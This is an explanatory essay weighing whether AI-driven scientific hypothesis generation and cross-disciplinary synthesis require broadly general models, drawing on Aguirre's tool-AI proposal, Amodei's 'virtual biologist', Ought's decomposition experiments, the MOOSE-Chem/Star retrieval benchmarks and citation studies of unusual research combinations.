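# Whether scientific hypothesis generation and cross-disciplinary synthesis need broadly general AI models

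## The dispute over broad and narrow AI in science

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that vary widely in breadth. Some do a single job, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Others, such as the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, can discuss protein chemistry, write software and draft a grant application. Whether science needs broad systems has become a policy question because some AI safety proposals would stop companies from building systems that are broad, highly capable and able to act on their own. Supporters of these proposals expect science to lose little, while critics think the largest gains, especially in medicine, depend on such systems.

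### Aguirre's case for tools

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of powerful AI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls on governments to prevent the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which the essay means one system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and the ability of a top human expert or better. Companies would build "tool AI" instead, which people can keep under control. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre asks how much of AI's benefit would survive, and answers that "we may lose surprisingly little". For science, the argument runs roughly as follows:

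1. Existing AI systems are already powerful, and people have only begun to use them.
2. Some of the most capable systems, including those for scientific prediction, are fairly narrow. They outdo people at their own tasks and need little computation.
3. Science already has its experts. A physicist with a good tool can do better physics, so nobody needs an AI that is itself a physicist.
4. If some great benefit does lie beyond the reach of tools, humanity can wait for it until someone can build the more powerful system safely.

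So a world without AGI keeps most of what AI can do for science.

Aguirre's argument depends most on the premise about experts, which assumes that people can supply whatever a narrow tool lacks, including knowledge of other fields. Aguirre offers no evidence that human scientists are good at supplying that knowledge. The support for the premise about existing systems is also weak. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of economic growth. This is a guess about growth, and it doesn't specify which discoveries would or wouldn't come.

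Aguirre concedes that cures for disease would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". The delay would hurt people who are ill now much more than humanity as a whole. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has a personal reason to stress this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

### Amodei's case for a virtual biologist

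The best-known statement of the opposing view is also Amodei's. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes what "powerful AI" could do for biology if all went well, and predicts 50 to 100 years of progress within five to ten. The reasoning has four main premises:

1. A tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most are techniques for measuring living things or altering them precisely, such as genome sequencing.
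2. A shortage of talent holds these discoveries back. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, many could have come years earlier, and successful projects often began as afterthoughts with little money.
3. Many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so different researchers could pursue them at the same time.
4. Powerful AI would supply the missing talent. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can work for days or weeks on a task without supervision.

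Amodei concludes from this that the rate of major discoveries could rise at least tenfold, but thinks a hundredfold rise is much less likely. Cells and animals take time to grow, and experiments often need several attempts.

The argument requires an AI that does far more than analyse data. Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, has laboratory robots or human staff run them, and invents new methods.

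Amodei presents the numbers as his own guesses. The essay also has a gap as an argument for breadth, because most of it concerns how much talent science has. Amodei does suggest that hundreds of discoveries are waiting for scientists who are "better at making connections" across existing biological knowledge, but that is breadth within biology. A system that knew all of biology and little else might make many of these discoveries, unless skills such as programming and mathematical reasoning come only with wider training. As proof of principle, Amodei offers AlphaFold, which the case for narrow AI also relies on, and AlphaProteo, a DeepMind system that designs proteins. He acknowledges that this is the success of a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

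Both authors have a stake in the dispute, since Anthropic sells general models and the Future of Life Institute campaigns against AGI. Their positions have shifted less than one might expect. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities while still holding that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. His sequel at the end of November called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project quotes that passage and disagrees with it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. On Aguirre's side, the physician Emilia Javorsky argues in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* that data, incentives and the complexity of biology hold back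 cancer cures more than a lack of intelligence does.

The dispute affects the case for banning general models. Aguirre promises that tools can revolutionise medicine and speed up discovery. If the most valuable discoveries need general models, a ban would sacrifice some of the benefits that the tool proposals are meant to preserve. If narrow models are enough, a ban would do little harm to science, and the hope of cures is a poor reason to take risks with AGI. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit organisation, described the first possibility bluntly when it introduced an interview with Javorsky, saying that if superintelligent AI really can cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is in effect letting people die.

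### How a language model learns

Almost all the systems in this dispute are neural networks, which use a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. A program gives the network an example, scores its output, calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the score, and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the score. It repeats this an enormous number of times. For AlphaFold, the score reflects how closely the predicted shape of a protein matches the shape measured in laboratories.

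A language model learns from text that has been cut into short pieces called tokens, and it is scored on how well it predicts the next one. Aguirre explains that this seemingly narrow task produces a general system because the text contains the products of many kinds of work, and a network can predict it well only by acquiring many different abilities.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For language models a simple rule gives a good estimate:

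training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustments takes about four more.

By the rule, training a language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on ten trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^9) × 10^13, or 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Aguirre cites an estimate of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That is some 80 times as much. By Aguirre's figure, AlphaFold took a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's total, or about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, so the small language model would need roughly a thousand times as much computation as AlphaFold.

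Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model, on data for a particular task. A chemistry laboratory could take a base model trained on text of every kind and fine-tune it on reaction data. The resulting model would be specialized for chemistry, but most of its training would have been on other subjects, so it is not obvious whether to call it narrow or general.

### Four meanings of "general"

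The difficulty with the chemistry model arises because "general" has several meanings. Someone who calls a model general may mean that it learned from data in many fields, can do many kinds of task, is very large, or can pursue a goal on its own. In practice these four properties often increase together. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, describes "scaling laws" that predict growth in general cognitive abilities as computing power increases. But a system can have some of the four properties without the others, as three cases illustrate. One is a frontier agent, an AI system that runs on one of the strongest models of its day and chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal.

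| System | Breadth of training data | Range of tasks | Size or compute | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold | Protein sequences and structures | Predicting protein structure | About 2 × 10^20 FLOP | None: it returns a prediction |
| Language model with 4 billion parameters | Text from many fields | Many, with uneven skill | About 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, if trained on ten trillion tokens | Low, unless someone connects it to other software |
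| Frontier agent | Text, code and images from many fields | Much of what a person can do at a computer | Above 10^25 FLOP | High: it plans and acts over many steps |

AlphaFold is at the low end of every column and the frontier agent is at the high end. Comparing them could show that the agent makes better hypotheses, but not whether this is due to its breadth of knowledge, its size, or its freedom to run a search, read the results and try again. The small language model is a more useful comparison because it combines broad data and many tasks with modest compute and little autonomy. It also shows that a small model can be broad, though whether anyone can build good small or narrow models without broad data is a separate question.

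Rules for AI also restrict different properties. A compute cap, a legal limit on training compute, restricts size but would allow a small general model. A rule against autonomous systems would allow even the largest model to answer questions.

Claims about drawing on distant fields mainly concern the first two columns. A general, or broad, model has learned from data in many fields and can do many kinds of task. A narrow model was trained for a single field or kind of task, or can be used only for one.

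### Tools that are also general

Aguirre's proposal would let science use some general models as well as narrow ones. Tool AI is AI that people keep under control by limiting its autonomy, generality or capability, so that it never has all three at a high level. Aguirre gives examples of systems with just one of these properties: an auction bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is highly capable. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and Aguirre would allow many of them under careful management. These include "oracles", which are general and highly capable but only answer questions.

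Two further designs would allow breadth within the limits. One combines several components, each well short of AGI, into a system whose work people can follow and check. In the other, developers would use perhaps half of a fixed computation budget for general training and the rest to develop very high ability in a narrower range of tasks. Aguirre expects this to produce superhuman skill in those tasks, supported by near-human general intelligence.

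Evidence that good hypotheses need broad knowledge would count against a ban on general models as such, but much of Aguirre's proposal would be unaffected. To undermine that part, a critic would have to show that science needs a single system with breadth, top-level ability and autonomy. Amodei's virtual biologist has all three, so it is the kind of system Aguirre wants to prevent.

Aguirre has some doubt about how firmly a system can be limited to two of the three properties. Pushing hard on one tends to raise the others, and it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Developers already turn language models into agents by wrapping them in extra software. If users can do the same to an oracle, allowing developers to build one comes close to allowing them to build an agent.

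Present-day laboratories fall between the two visions. According to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), scientists there are using agents that run on Claude to speed up analysis, annotation and coordination. The underlying model is general, but the agents do an assistant's work, which is far from the role of the virtual biologist. Their use offers little evidence about who should come up with the ideas.

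### From known facts to a new hypothesis

Hypothesis generation means proposing an explanation or a method that nobody has tested. Cross-disciplinary synthesis means combining knowledge from different fields, which is one way to arrive at a hypothesis. The gene-editing technique CRISPR, one of Amodei's examples, illustrates both.

Geneticists wanted to change a chosen gene in a living cell. Microbiologists were studying how bacteria defend themselves against viruses. A bacterium stores short stretches of viral DNA and makes guide molecules from them, and an enzyme that carries such a guide cuts any DNA that matches it. The new hypothesis was that a guide matching some other gene would make the enzyme cut that gene instead. One can divide the work behind such a hypothesis into five steps:

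- **Splitting the problem.** To edit a gene, a scientist needs a way to find the right place in the DNA and a way to cut it there.
- **Finding a distant idea.** The bacterial defence does both, but the research on it belonged to microbiology.
- **Combining ideas.** The scientist replaces the guide that matches a virus with one that matches the chosen gene.
- **Judging the result.** Other editing methods already existed, so someone had to decide that this one deserved time in the laboratory.
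- **Testing it.** Experiments show whether the enzyme cuts the intended gene in living cells and leaves the others alone.

Amodei says that the bacterial system CRISPR was known in the 1980s but that people took another 25 years to see its use for gene editing, and he treats the delay as a sign of missed connections. The history supports this only in part. Researchers described the repeated sequences in 1987, but no experiment showed that they protect bacteria from viruses until 2007, about five years before their use in gene editing. For most of those 25 years, even a reader who knew every field would have lacked that crucial fact.

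The five steps require different abilities, so a narrow model might manage some and fail at others. A model trained only on protein structures could help with testing, for instance by predicting how the enzyme binds to DNA, but it could not have suggested that someone with a problem in human genetics should read about bacteria.

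## Whether research splits into steps that can be checked one by one

The five steps behind the CRISPR hypothesis are easy to list in hindsight, but a team may not have been able to give each one to a different person or machine. If research can be split this way, scientists could use narrow models for much of it, bring in broad knowledge only where a step needs it, and check the work at each handover. If not, one person or model has to work through the whole problem.

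### Discovery as search

Herbert Simon, a psychologist and one of the founders of AI, thought that scientific discovery was ordinary problem-solving. In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* (1995), he sums it up as "heuristic search in one or more problem spaces", together with the recognition of cues. A problem space is a set of options, such as all the formulas that might fit some data. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing where to look next.

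BACON, a family of programs that Simon built with colleagues, worked this way. It rediscovered Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to complete an orbit (P). Two rules do most of the work. If two quantities rise together, look at their ratio; if one rises as the other falls, look at their product. With the Earth's values set to 1, the search runs like this:

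| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies those two and gets D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies D/P by D²/P and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. No step takes special insight, and anyone with a calculator can check each one.

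Simon also cited an experiment in which four of fourteen college students found the same law from the figures, without being told what the figures were. A historian had reconstructed in detail how Hans Krebs discovered the way the body makes urea, and another program, KEKADA, simulated that discovery. Simon admitted that programs making new discoveries were still "all too rare".

The philosopher Stephen Downes objects in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* that Simon's claims about the discovery process lack evidence and disregard its social side. The Kepler example also has a gap, because whoever ran the program had already chosen the two columns of data. Simon partly accepts this point, writing that major discoveries often have to wait for a better way to represent the problem, such as differential equations, or for a new instrument. He also advises scientists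 to choose problems for which they have a "secret weapon", such as a different background from most people in the field. So even on Simon's theory, breadth of knowledge affects which searches a scientist can start.

### Bounded tasks and broad knowledge

Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes "Comprehensive AI Services", a large collection of systems that each perform particular tasks. Together they could do whatever people want from AGI, including developing new systems. Drexler starts from research and development, which already consists of component tasks that engineers can inspect, reorganise and automate one at a time. In a 2018 talk on the Effective Altruism website, he calls them "relatively narrow technical tasks". If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate these, and no system needs to pursue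 research as an open-ended goal of its own.

Drexler is mostly thinking of AI research, where experiments run on computers and engineers soon learn from a test score whether a change has helped. Biologists rarely get results that quickly. He also concedes that people still have to define the space an automated search explores, and he expects this to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

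Drexler's position allows for systems with broad knowledge. One of his examples is translation, a bounded task that ends when the translated text is produced. Deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology could still make the translation better, so developers can limit what a system does without limiting what it knows. In research, picking which of 15 papers would help with a problem is also a tightly bounded task, but it may take knowledge of several fields. Splitting research into steps therefore weakens the case for a single autonomous scientist more than the case for general models.

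### When people see only part of a problem

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, used human volunteers to test whether people can solve a complex problem by dividing it into self-contained parts, each of which someone can handle without knowing the whole. It called this approach "factored cognition".

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes an experiment from autumn 2018 in which each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then passed the code and notes to someone who had not seen any of the earlier work. It reports that the players solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read. The same player made the most progress when someone earlier had isolated a task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that required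 no understanding of the rest of the problem. An organiser later said there wasn't much to conclude, since the trouble could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

In a later experiment on checking, Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it whose chance of being true was either 90% or more, or 10% or less. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Judges who had not read the review saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. An argument passed only if all its steps passed.

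Of the 49 claims, 24 were true and 25 were false. When judges saw a claim with no argument, their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike. With the fullest arguments, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones, an accuracy of 69%. But the researchers chose the best rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results. Two other rules gave 59% and 55%, and rejecting every claim would have given 51%.

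Under one rule, nine false claims got through, and in eight of those cases the judges had failed to notice missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The supporting steps showed that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but none showed that the politics was the reason for the excitement. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic approach to history. The second expert could not point out the missing evidence, because a quotation cannot show that something is absent.

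These were volunteers judging film reviews, so the percentages are weak evidence about science. But the same kind of failure can occur in research. All the results that a hypothesis relies on may be sound while the link between them is missing, and someone who checks the results one at a time won't see the gap.

### An equation for making a hypothesis

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MOOSE-Chem*, gave decomposition a mathematical form. They assume that most hypotheses in chemistry combine the background of a research problem with a few inspirations, meaning pieces of existing knowledge that nobody had linked to the problem before. A language model then alternates between two tasks. In inspiration retrieval it picks a useful inspiration out of the literature, and in hypothesis composition it turns the problem and that inspiration into a stated hypothesis. The equation is:

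P(h | b) ≈ ∏ [ P(iⱼ | b, hⱼ₋₁, I) × P(hⱼ | b, iⱼ, hⱼ₋₁) ], for j = 1 to k

The symbols have these meanings:

- b is the background: the research question, a survey of existing methods, or both.
- h is the finished hypothesis.
- P(h | b) is the probability of arriving at h given b. The vertical bar means "given".
- k is the number of inspirations, usually between one and three in chemistry.
- I is the whole body of literature that the model can search.
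- iⱼ is the inspiration that the model retrieves in round j.
- hⱼ is the partial hypothesis after round j. It starts out empty, as h₀, and after the last round it is h.
- ∏ means that one multiplies the expression in brackets for every round.

The left-hand factor in the brackets is the chance of retrieving the right inspiration, and the right-hand factor is the chance of using it correctly. The CRISPR hypothesis needs only one round. The background b is the problem of changing a chosen gene, i₁ is the bacterial defence against viruses, and h₁ is the proposal to give the bacterial enzyme a different guide.

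The equation is approximate partly because many routes could in principle lead to the same hypothesis, and an exact version would have to add up their probabilities. In *MOOSE-Star*, which builds on the earlier work, Yang and Bing (2026) avoid this sum by assuming that each hypothesis has a single minimal set of inspirations, in a fixed order. They also assume that the partial hypothesis carries over everything that matters from earlier rounds. If that holds, a different model or person could take over at each round. Ought's relay players similarly depended on the notes they inherited, which often left out things that mattered.

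The equation covers only finding and combining ideas. It has no term for choosing the question, and Yang and colleagues rank the finished hypotheses in a separate stage.

### Why stepwise search looks so much cheaper

Yang and Bing use the equation to explain why it is hard to train a model to go straight from a background to a hypothesis. They put the scientific literature at about 10^7 papers. If a hypothesis needs three inspirations and the model has to find them all at once, it has to search 10^7 × 10^7 × 10^7 = 10^21 combinations. If it can find them one at a time, it has to search 3 × 10^7 papers, about 33 trillion times fewer candidates.

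A search tree could reduce the number further. Suppose a program sorts the papers into groups of up to 15, sorts those groups into larger groups, and so on. Since 15^6 is about 11 million, the model could reach any paper in six correct choices, and all three in 18. But this assumes the model never takes a wrong branch. In Yang and Bing's own test, on 3,035 papers, three correct choices would have been enough, but the search took about 68 on average.

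Stepwise search reduces the number of trials from 10^21 to 3 × 10^7 only if each step can be checked on its own. Imagine a lock with three dials, each with ten million positions. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, a thief can set the dials one after another, trying at most 3 × 10^7 positions. If the lock gives no sign until all three are right, the thief may have to try all 10^21 combinations.

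The 10^21 figure also exaggerates how hard the direct approach is, because a trained model doesn't choose papers at random. Yang and Bing had R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, write complete hypotheses from the background alone, a method they call brute force. An attempt passed if it scored at least 8 out of 12 against every part of the published hypothesis. The pass rate was 9.46% for papers with one inspiration, 1.17% for two and 0.23% for three. Each additional inspiration therefore cut the rate by a factor of about five to eight, far less than the factor of ten million expected from random choice.

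### What a check is worth

The same model also attempted retrieval and composition separately. For papers with three inspirations, it succeeded at retrieval 24.22% of the time and at composition 25.75% of the time. These rates let us estimate how much checking helps.

If the model goes through all three rounds and nobody checks anything, all six steps have to succeed. The chance of that is (0.2422 × 0.2575)^3, or about 0.024%, so splitting up the work has cut the success rate to roughly a tenth of the brute-force rate.

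Now suppose that someone can tell after each round whether it has succeeded, and can have the model try again if it hasn't. A round succeeds 0.2422 × 0.2575 = 6.2% of the time, so it takes about 16 attempts on average, and three rounds take about 48. Brute force takes about 430. If someone can check retrieval and composition separately, the model needs only about 24 single steps. The same calculation for papers with fewer inspirations gives:

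| Inspirations | Unchecked chain succeeds | Brute force succeeds | Average brute-force attempts | Average attempts, checking each round | Average single steps, checking each step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.3% | 9.46% | 11 | 19 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.33% | 1.17% | 85 | 35 | 17 |
| 3 | 0.024% | 0.23% | 434 | 48 | 24 |

Generating a hypothesis through a chain of unchecked steps is always less efficient than brute-force search. When the hypothesis needs only one inspiration, checking each round isn't worth the effort either. Working in steps takes much less effort than brute force when a hypothesis has several parts and someone can verify each part before the model moves on.

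The calculation treats the steps as independent, which they are not. In Yang and Bing's side test on 500 papers with three inspirations, the third composition step passed 44.2% of the time when the model could see the correct earlier parts of the hypothesis, and 32.8% when it couldn't. An uncaught early mistake could lower the pass rate further.

Retrieval was also easier than a real search in one respect, since the model chose from pools of 15 papers, where a random guess is right 6.7% of the time, and a real search covers millions. But the model got credit only for the paper the original scientists had cited, although a related paper might have served as well. The pass criteria for the other tasks also differ, since a composition step has to match one part of the published hypothesis, while a brute-force attempt has to match all of them at once.

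Finally, the size of the chain's advantage depends heavily on the LLM judge, the language model that scores the output. In the main comparison, R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B scored its own output. In the side test the judge was Gemini-3-Flash, and brute force passed 1.71% of the time instead of 0.23%. At the side test's rates, and with retrieval unchanged, brute force needs about 58 attempts and the chain with a check after each round needs about 32. The chain's advantage shrinks from nine to one to less than two to one. This makes the size of the advantage very uncertain, but the smaller ratio isn't a better estimate, because Yang and Bing did not design the side test for this comparison and it used only a subset of the papers.

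### What the benchmark supplies in advance

In these experiments, a step can be checked because the answer is already known. MOOSE-Star relies on a hindsight benchmark, a test that asks a model to reconstruct the idea of a paper that scientists have already written. The benchmark's makers know which earlier papers inspired that idea.

This affects Yang and Bing's most striking comparison. On 109 papers, brute force matched MOOSE-Star's hypothesis for about 38.5% of papers after about 9,500 attempts each, and for about 8% of the papers with three inspirations. MOOSE-Star completed all 109 with at most about 6,000 model calls per paper, but a paper counted as completed once the search had reached the inspirations known from hindsight and composed a hypothesis from them. The collection contained those inspirations, so a long enough search was bound to reach them.

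A scientist with an unsolved problem has no such signal to stop. MOOSE-Star's procedure allows for one composition for each paper the search returns, and in the 3,035-paper test the right paper came up, on average, only after several hundred others. Without the answer key, the scientist would have to decide which of hundreds of hypotheses from a single round to keep. The brute-force result is still evidence against trying to get complex hypotheses by asking a model the same question thousands of times, but it is much weaker evidence that stepwise search would succeed in new research.

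The benchmark also supplies the research question, and a good question can contain much of the answer. One of Yang and Bing's test cases is the question of how to help microglia, the immune cells of the brain and spinal cord, survive a spinal injury "by regulating lysosomal integrity and autophagy flux". Lysosomes are the compartments in which cells break down waste, and autophagy is the process that brings the waste there. The two inspirations are a review of lysosome damage in nervous system injuries and a study linking autophagy to the production of lysosomes. The search ranked the review 12th and the study 1st out of 3,035 papers, which is a good result, but both papers' topics were already in the question.

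Yang and colleagues saw this risk in chemistry and wrote stricter versions of their background questions, because an insightful question can hint at the direction of the hypothesis. But even a strict question is one that a scientist has already found worth asking, so most of the work of splitting the problem, the first of the five steps in the CRISPR example, is finished before the test begins.

### Ideas that no paper contains

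Retrieval can find only what somebody has written down. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks that some of the greatest discoveries require something else. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses Einstein's general theory of relativity as a case study, and borrows a distinction from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction works out what follows from a known rule. Induction infers a rule from many observations. Abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. The argument is roughly:

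1. Induction could not have produced general relativity, because there was almost nothing to learn from. Newton's theory fitted the observations extremely well. Astronomers knew of one anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, and blamed it on an undiscovered planet.
2. Deduction could not have produced the theory's axioms, because deduction has to start from axioms.
3. Einstein reached a central axiom by abduction. He imagined someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and came to see gravity and acceleration as locally equivalent. This drew on a physical sense of what falling is like.
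4. Language models manipulate text and have no such physical sense, so they cannot make the same jump.

Zahavy grants that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive relativity. He also grants that a model might notice that Maxwell's equations conflict with Newton's absolute time, and that current systems could in principle find the error that set Einstein back by two years. He restricts his proposal to the physical sciences, so successes in pure mathematics don't refute it directly.

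The last premise is the weak one. Einstein's use of bodily imagination doesn't show that nothing else would have worked, and Zahavy offers no experiment to settle this. He says that the ARC puzzles, in which a solver infers a hidden rule from a few coloured grids, require an abductive leap. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, report that top models struggled to exceed 9% on the original version of this test in early 2024, and that OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% by the end of that year. Language models can evidently do some abduction. It is still disputed whether new physics requires a sense of the physical world, and whether a model could acquire a good enough substitute from text.

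Zahavy's example also includes a step that fits the retrieval equation well. By 1912 Einstein had realised that he needed the mathematics of curvature, which he did not know. He asked the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, who identified the Riemann curvature tensor as the right object. The tensor was an inspiration from a distant field, and a specialist could supply it once Einstein knew what to ask for.

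The usual reply to Zahavy is that very little research resembles general relativity. Yang and colleagues say that most hypotheses in chemistry recombine known ideas, and that chemists they consulted agree. Their benchmark has 51 papers, 27 of them from *Nature* or *Science*, and chemistry PhD students divided each one into a background and a few inspirations. This shows that prominent work can have such a structure, but not how common it is, since the students were looking for it. Yang and Bing's much larger collection of 108,717 papers can't show how common it is either, because it includes a paper only if an automated check found that the background and inspirations were enough to yield the hypothesis.

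The reply is probably right about ordinary research. It is less reassuring if, as Amodei believes, a tiny number of discoveries drives most progress in biology, because those discoveries could be the hardest to split into steps. But Amodei's examples are mostly techniques, and CRISPR gene editing, at least, looks much more like a recombination of existing ideas than a new axiom.

### Where human judgment comes in

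Agrawal and colleagues, who are economists, divide research into four stages and ask what people contribute to each. They write the productivity of science as a product:

ω = α × β × γ × δ

Here α stands for productivity in generating questions, β in generating ideas, γ in designing candidates to test, and δ in testing them. The running example is the search for a drug that binds to a faulty protein. If one candidate molecule in a hundred works and a laboratory can test ten a month, it will find a drug in ten months on average. A model that raises the success rate to one in ten shortens that to a month. A narrow tool can therefore be very valuable, but because the terms multiply, even an excellent design tool achieves little if the team rarely comes up with a question worth pursuing.

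At the question stage, an algorithm can find patterns that people would miss, but somebody has to recognise which ones matter. Agrawal and colleagues describe Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan's study of bail decisions, which found that defendants' appearance predicted judges' decisions, though it wasn't clear which features counted. An algorithm altered mug shots to make release more likely. People then compared the original and altered pictures and turned the pattern into a hypothesis by naming two differences: in the altered pictures, the defendants looked better groomed and had fuller faces.

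At the idea stage, the difficulty is the number of combinations. A set of n ideas has 2^n − 1 possible combinations, or about 10^15 for 50 ideas. People may need judgment to decide which small fraction of these deserves attention, and then whether a given combination is good enough to pursue. At the design stage, people reject candidates that make no physical sense and weigh competing aims, such as a drug's effectiveness and its safety. In testing, they may have to judge how plausible a hypothesis was before the evidence came in.

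Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes human judgment will remain indispensable, and they don't rule out that AI will come to match it. Their division still helps show where a chain of narrow tools would get its checks. A laboratory can test whether a molecule binds to a protein and use the result to decide whether to try another. No comparable test can show whether a team has asked the right question or picked a promising idea from another field, and the check there is usually the opinion of someone who knows enough to judge.

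## Finding a useful idea in a distant field

General models seem to have their clearest advantage in the second of the five steps, finding a distant idea. A narrow model can't suggest an idea from a field missing from its training data. This advantage matters for policy only if good research often depends on distant ideas and cheaper tools can't find them.

### Unusual combinations and citations

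Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, looked for unusual combinations in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. They took every pair of works that a paper cites, noted which two journals the works came from, and counted how often those journals appeared together in all the papers of that year. Then they shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number to and from each paper the same, and counted again. This gives each pair of journals a score:

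z = (actual count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

The score is positive when scientists combine the two journals more often than chance would predict, and negative when they do so less often. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

A paper with many references has many such scores. Uzzi and colleagues used the median to measure how conventional the bulk of its sources were. If the 10th percentile was below zero, they counted the paper as having unusual combinations. A "hit" was a paper in the top 5% for citations over its first eight years. For papers from 1990 to 2000, the hit rates were:

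| Bulk of the sources | With unusual combinations | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More conventional than the median paper | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional than the median paper | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most successful papers added something unusual to a very familiar base. Unusual combinations without that base did little better than the average of 5%.

However, an unusual pair of journals is not the same as a distant idea. Some disciplines often cite each other, and only 40.1% of the pairs that crossed disciplines in the 1990s had negative scores. Scientists also cite papers for many reasons, so a reference list can't show which source gave them the idea.

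Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, measured surprise with a model that predicts which combinations will appear next year. For a set of keywords, the expected number of papers is:

λ = (Σ_d ∏_i θ_id) × ∏_i r_i

Here θ_id is the share of keyword i that belongs to field d, and r_i is the keyword's popularity. Suppose there are two fields, and two keywords each belong 90% to the first and 10% to the second. The bracket is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the second keyword's shares are reversed, the bracket falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A lower λ means a more surprising paper. Shi and Evans ran the model once on keywords and once on the journals each paper cites.

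Shi and Evans scored about ten million biomedical papers published up to 2000 on how surprising their keywords and journals were, and defined a hit as a paper in the top 10% for citations in its year. Papers with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising journals were four times as likely. Among papers highly surprising in both ways, nearly half were hits. Shi and Evans also studied "expeditions", in which scientists publish for an audience far from their own field. The most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits, and expeditions predicted success better than unusual careers or unusually mixed teams did.

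These figures probably overstate the value of distant ideas, because they cover only published papers. If most far-fetched ideas fail in the laboratory or at peer review, the published ones will make the strategy look more successful than it is. Shi and Evans acknowledge this limit, and also that they haven't shown that expeditions cause the success.

Citations are an imperfect measure of discovery, too. One of the most cited papers ever written introduced a program for searching protein and DNA databases, and it is cited largely because many people use the program. It was in the 97th percentile for surprising journals but only the 15th for surprising keywords. Papers that won Nobel prizes in medicine had very surprising keywords, but their journals were less surprising than average. Shi and Evans think this is because prize committees undervalue work that crosses fields. Another possible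 reason is that the deepest discoveries in medicine mostly combine ideas from familiar fields.

### What scientists say in laboratory meetings

To study scientists while their ideas were still forming, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university and recorded their weekly meetings. Dunbar's *How scientists think* reports 99 analogies from 16 of these meetings. Forty compared things within the same organism, 57 drew on another organism, and only two came from outside biology. One of those two compared a chance laboratory result to a monkey typing Shakespeare. Scientists used both outside analogies to explain a point to colleagues, and neither helped anyone form a hypothesis.

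The scientists mostly looked to other organisms for new hypotheses. For example, someone who wanted to know what a malaria gene does might look at a similar gene in clams. Dunbar later found that scientists looked further afield after a series of unexpected results, but still within biology (quoted in Mixing Memory, *Self-Perpetuating Paradigms*, 2005).

In 31 of the 57 comparisons with other organisms, the scientists found the analogy by typing their gene's sequence into a computer, which searched a database for genes with similar sequences. So a very narrow tool supplied more than half of these analogies. It could do this because the database covered many organisms and because genes with similar sequences often have similar functions.

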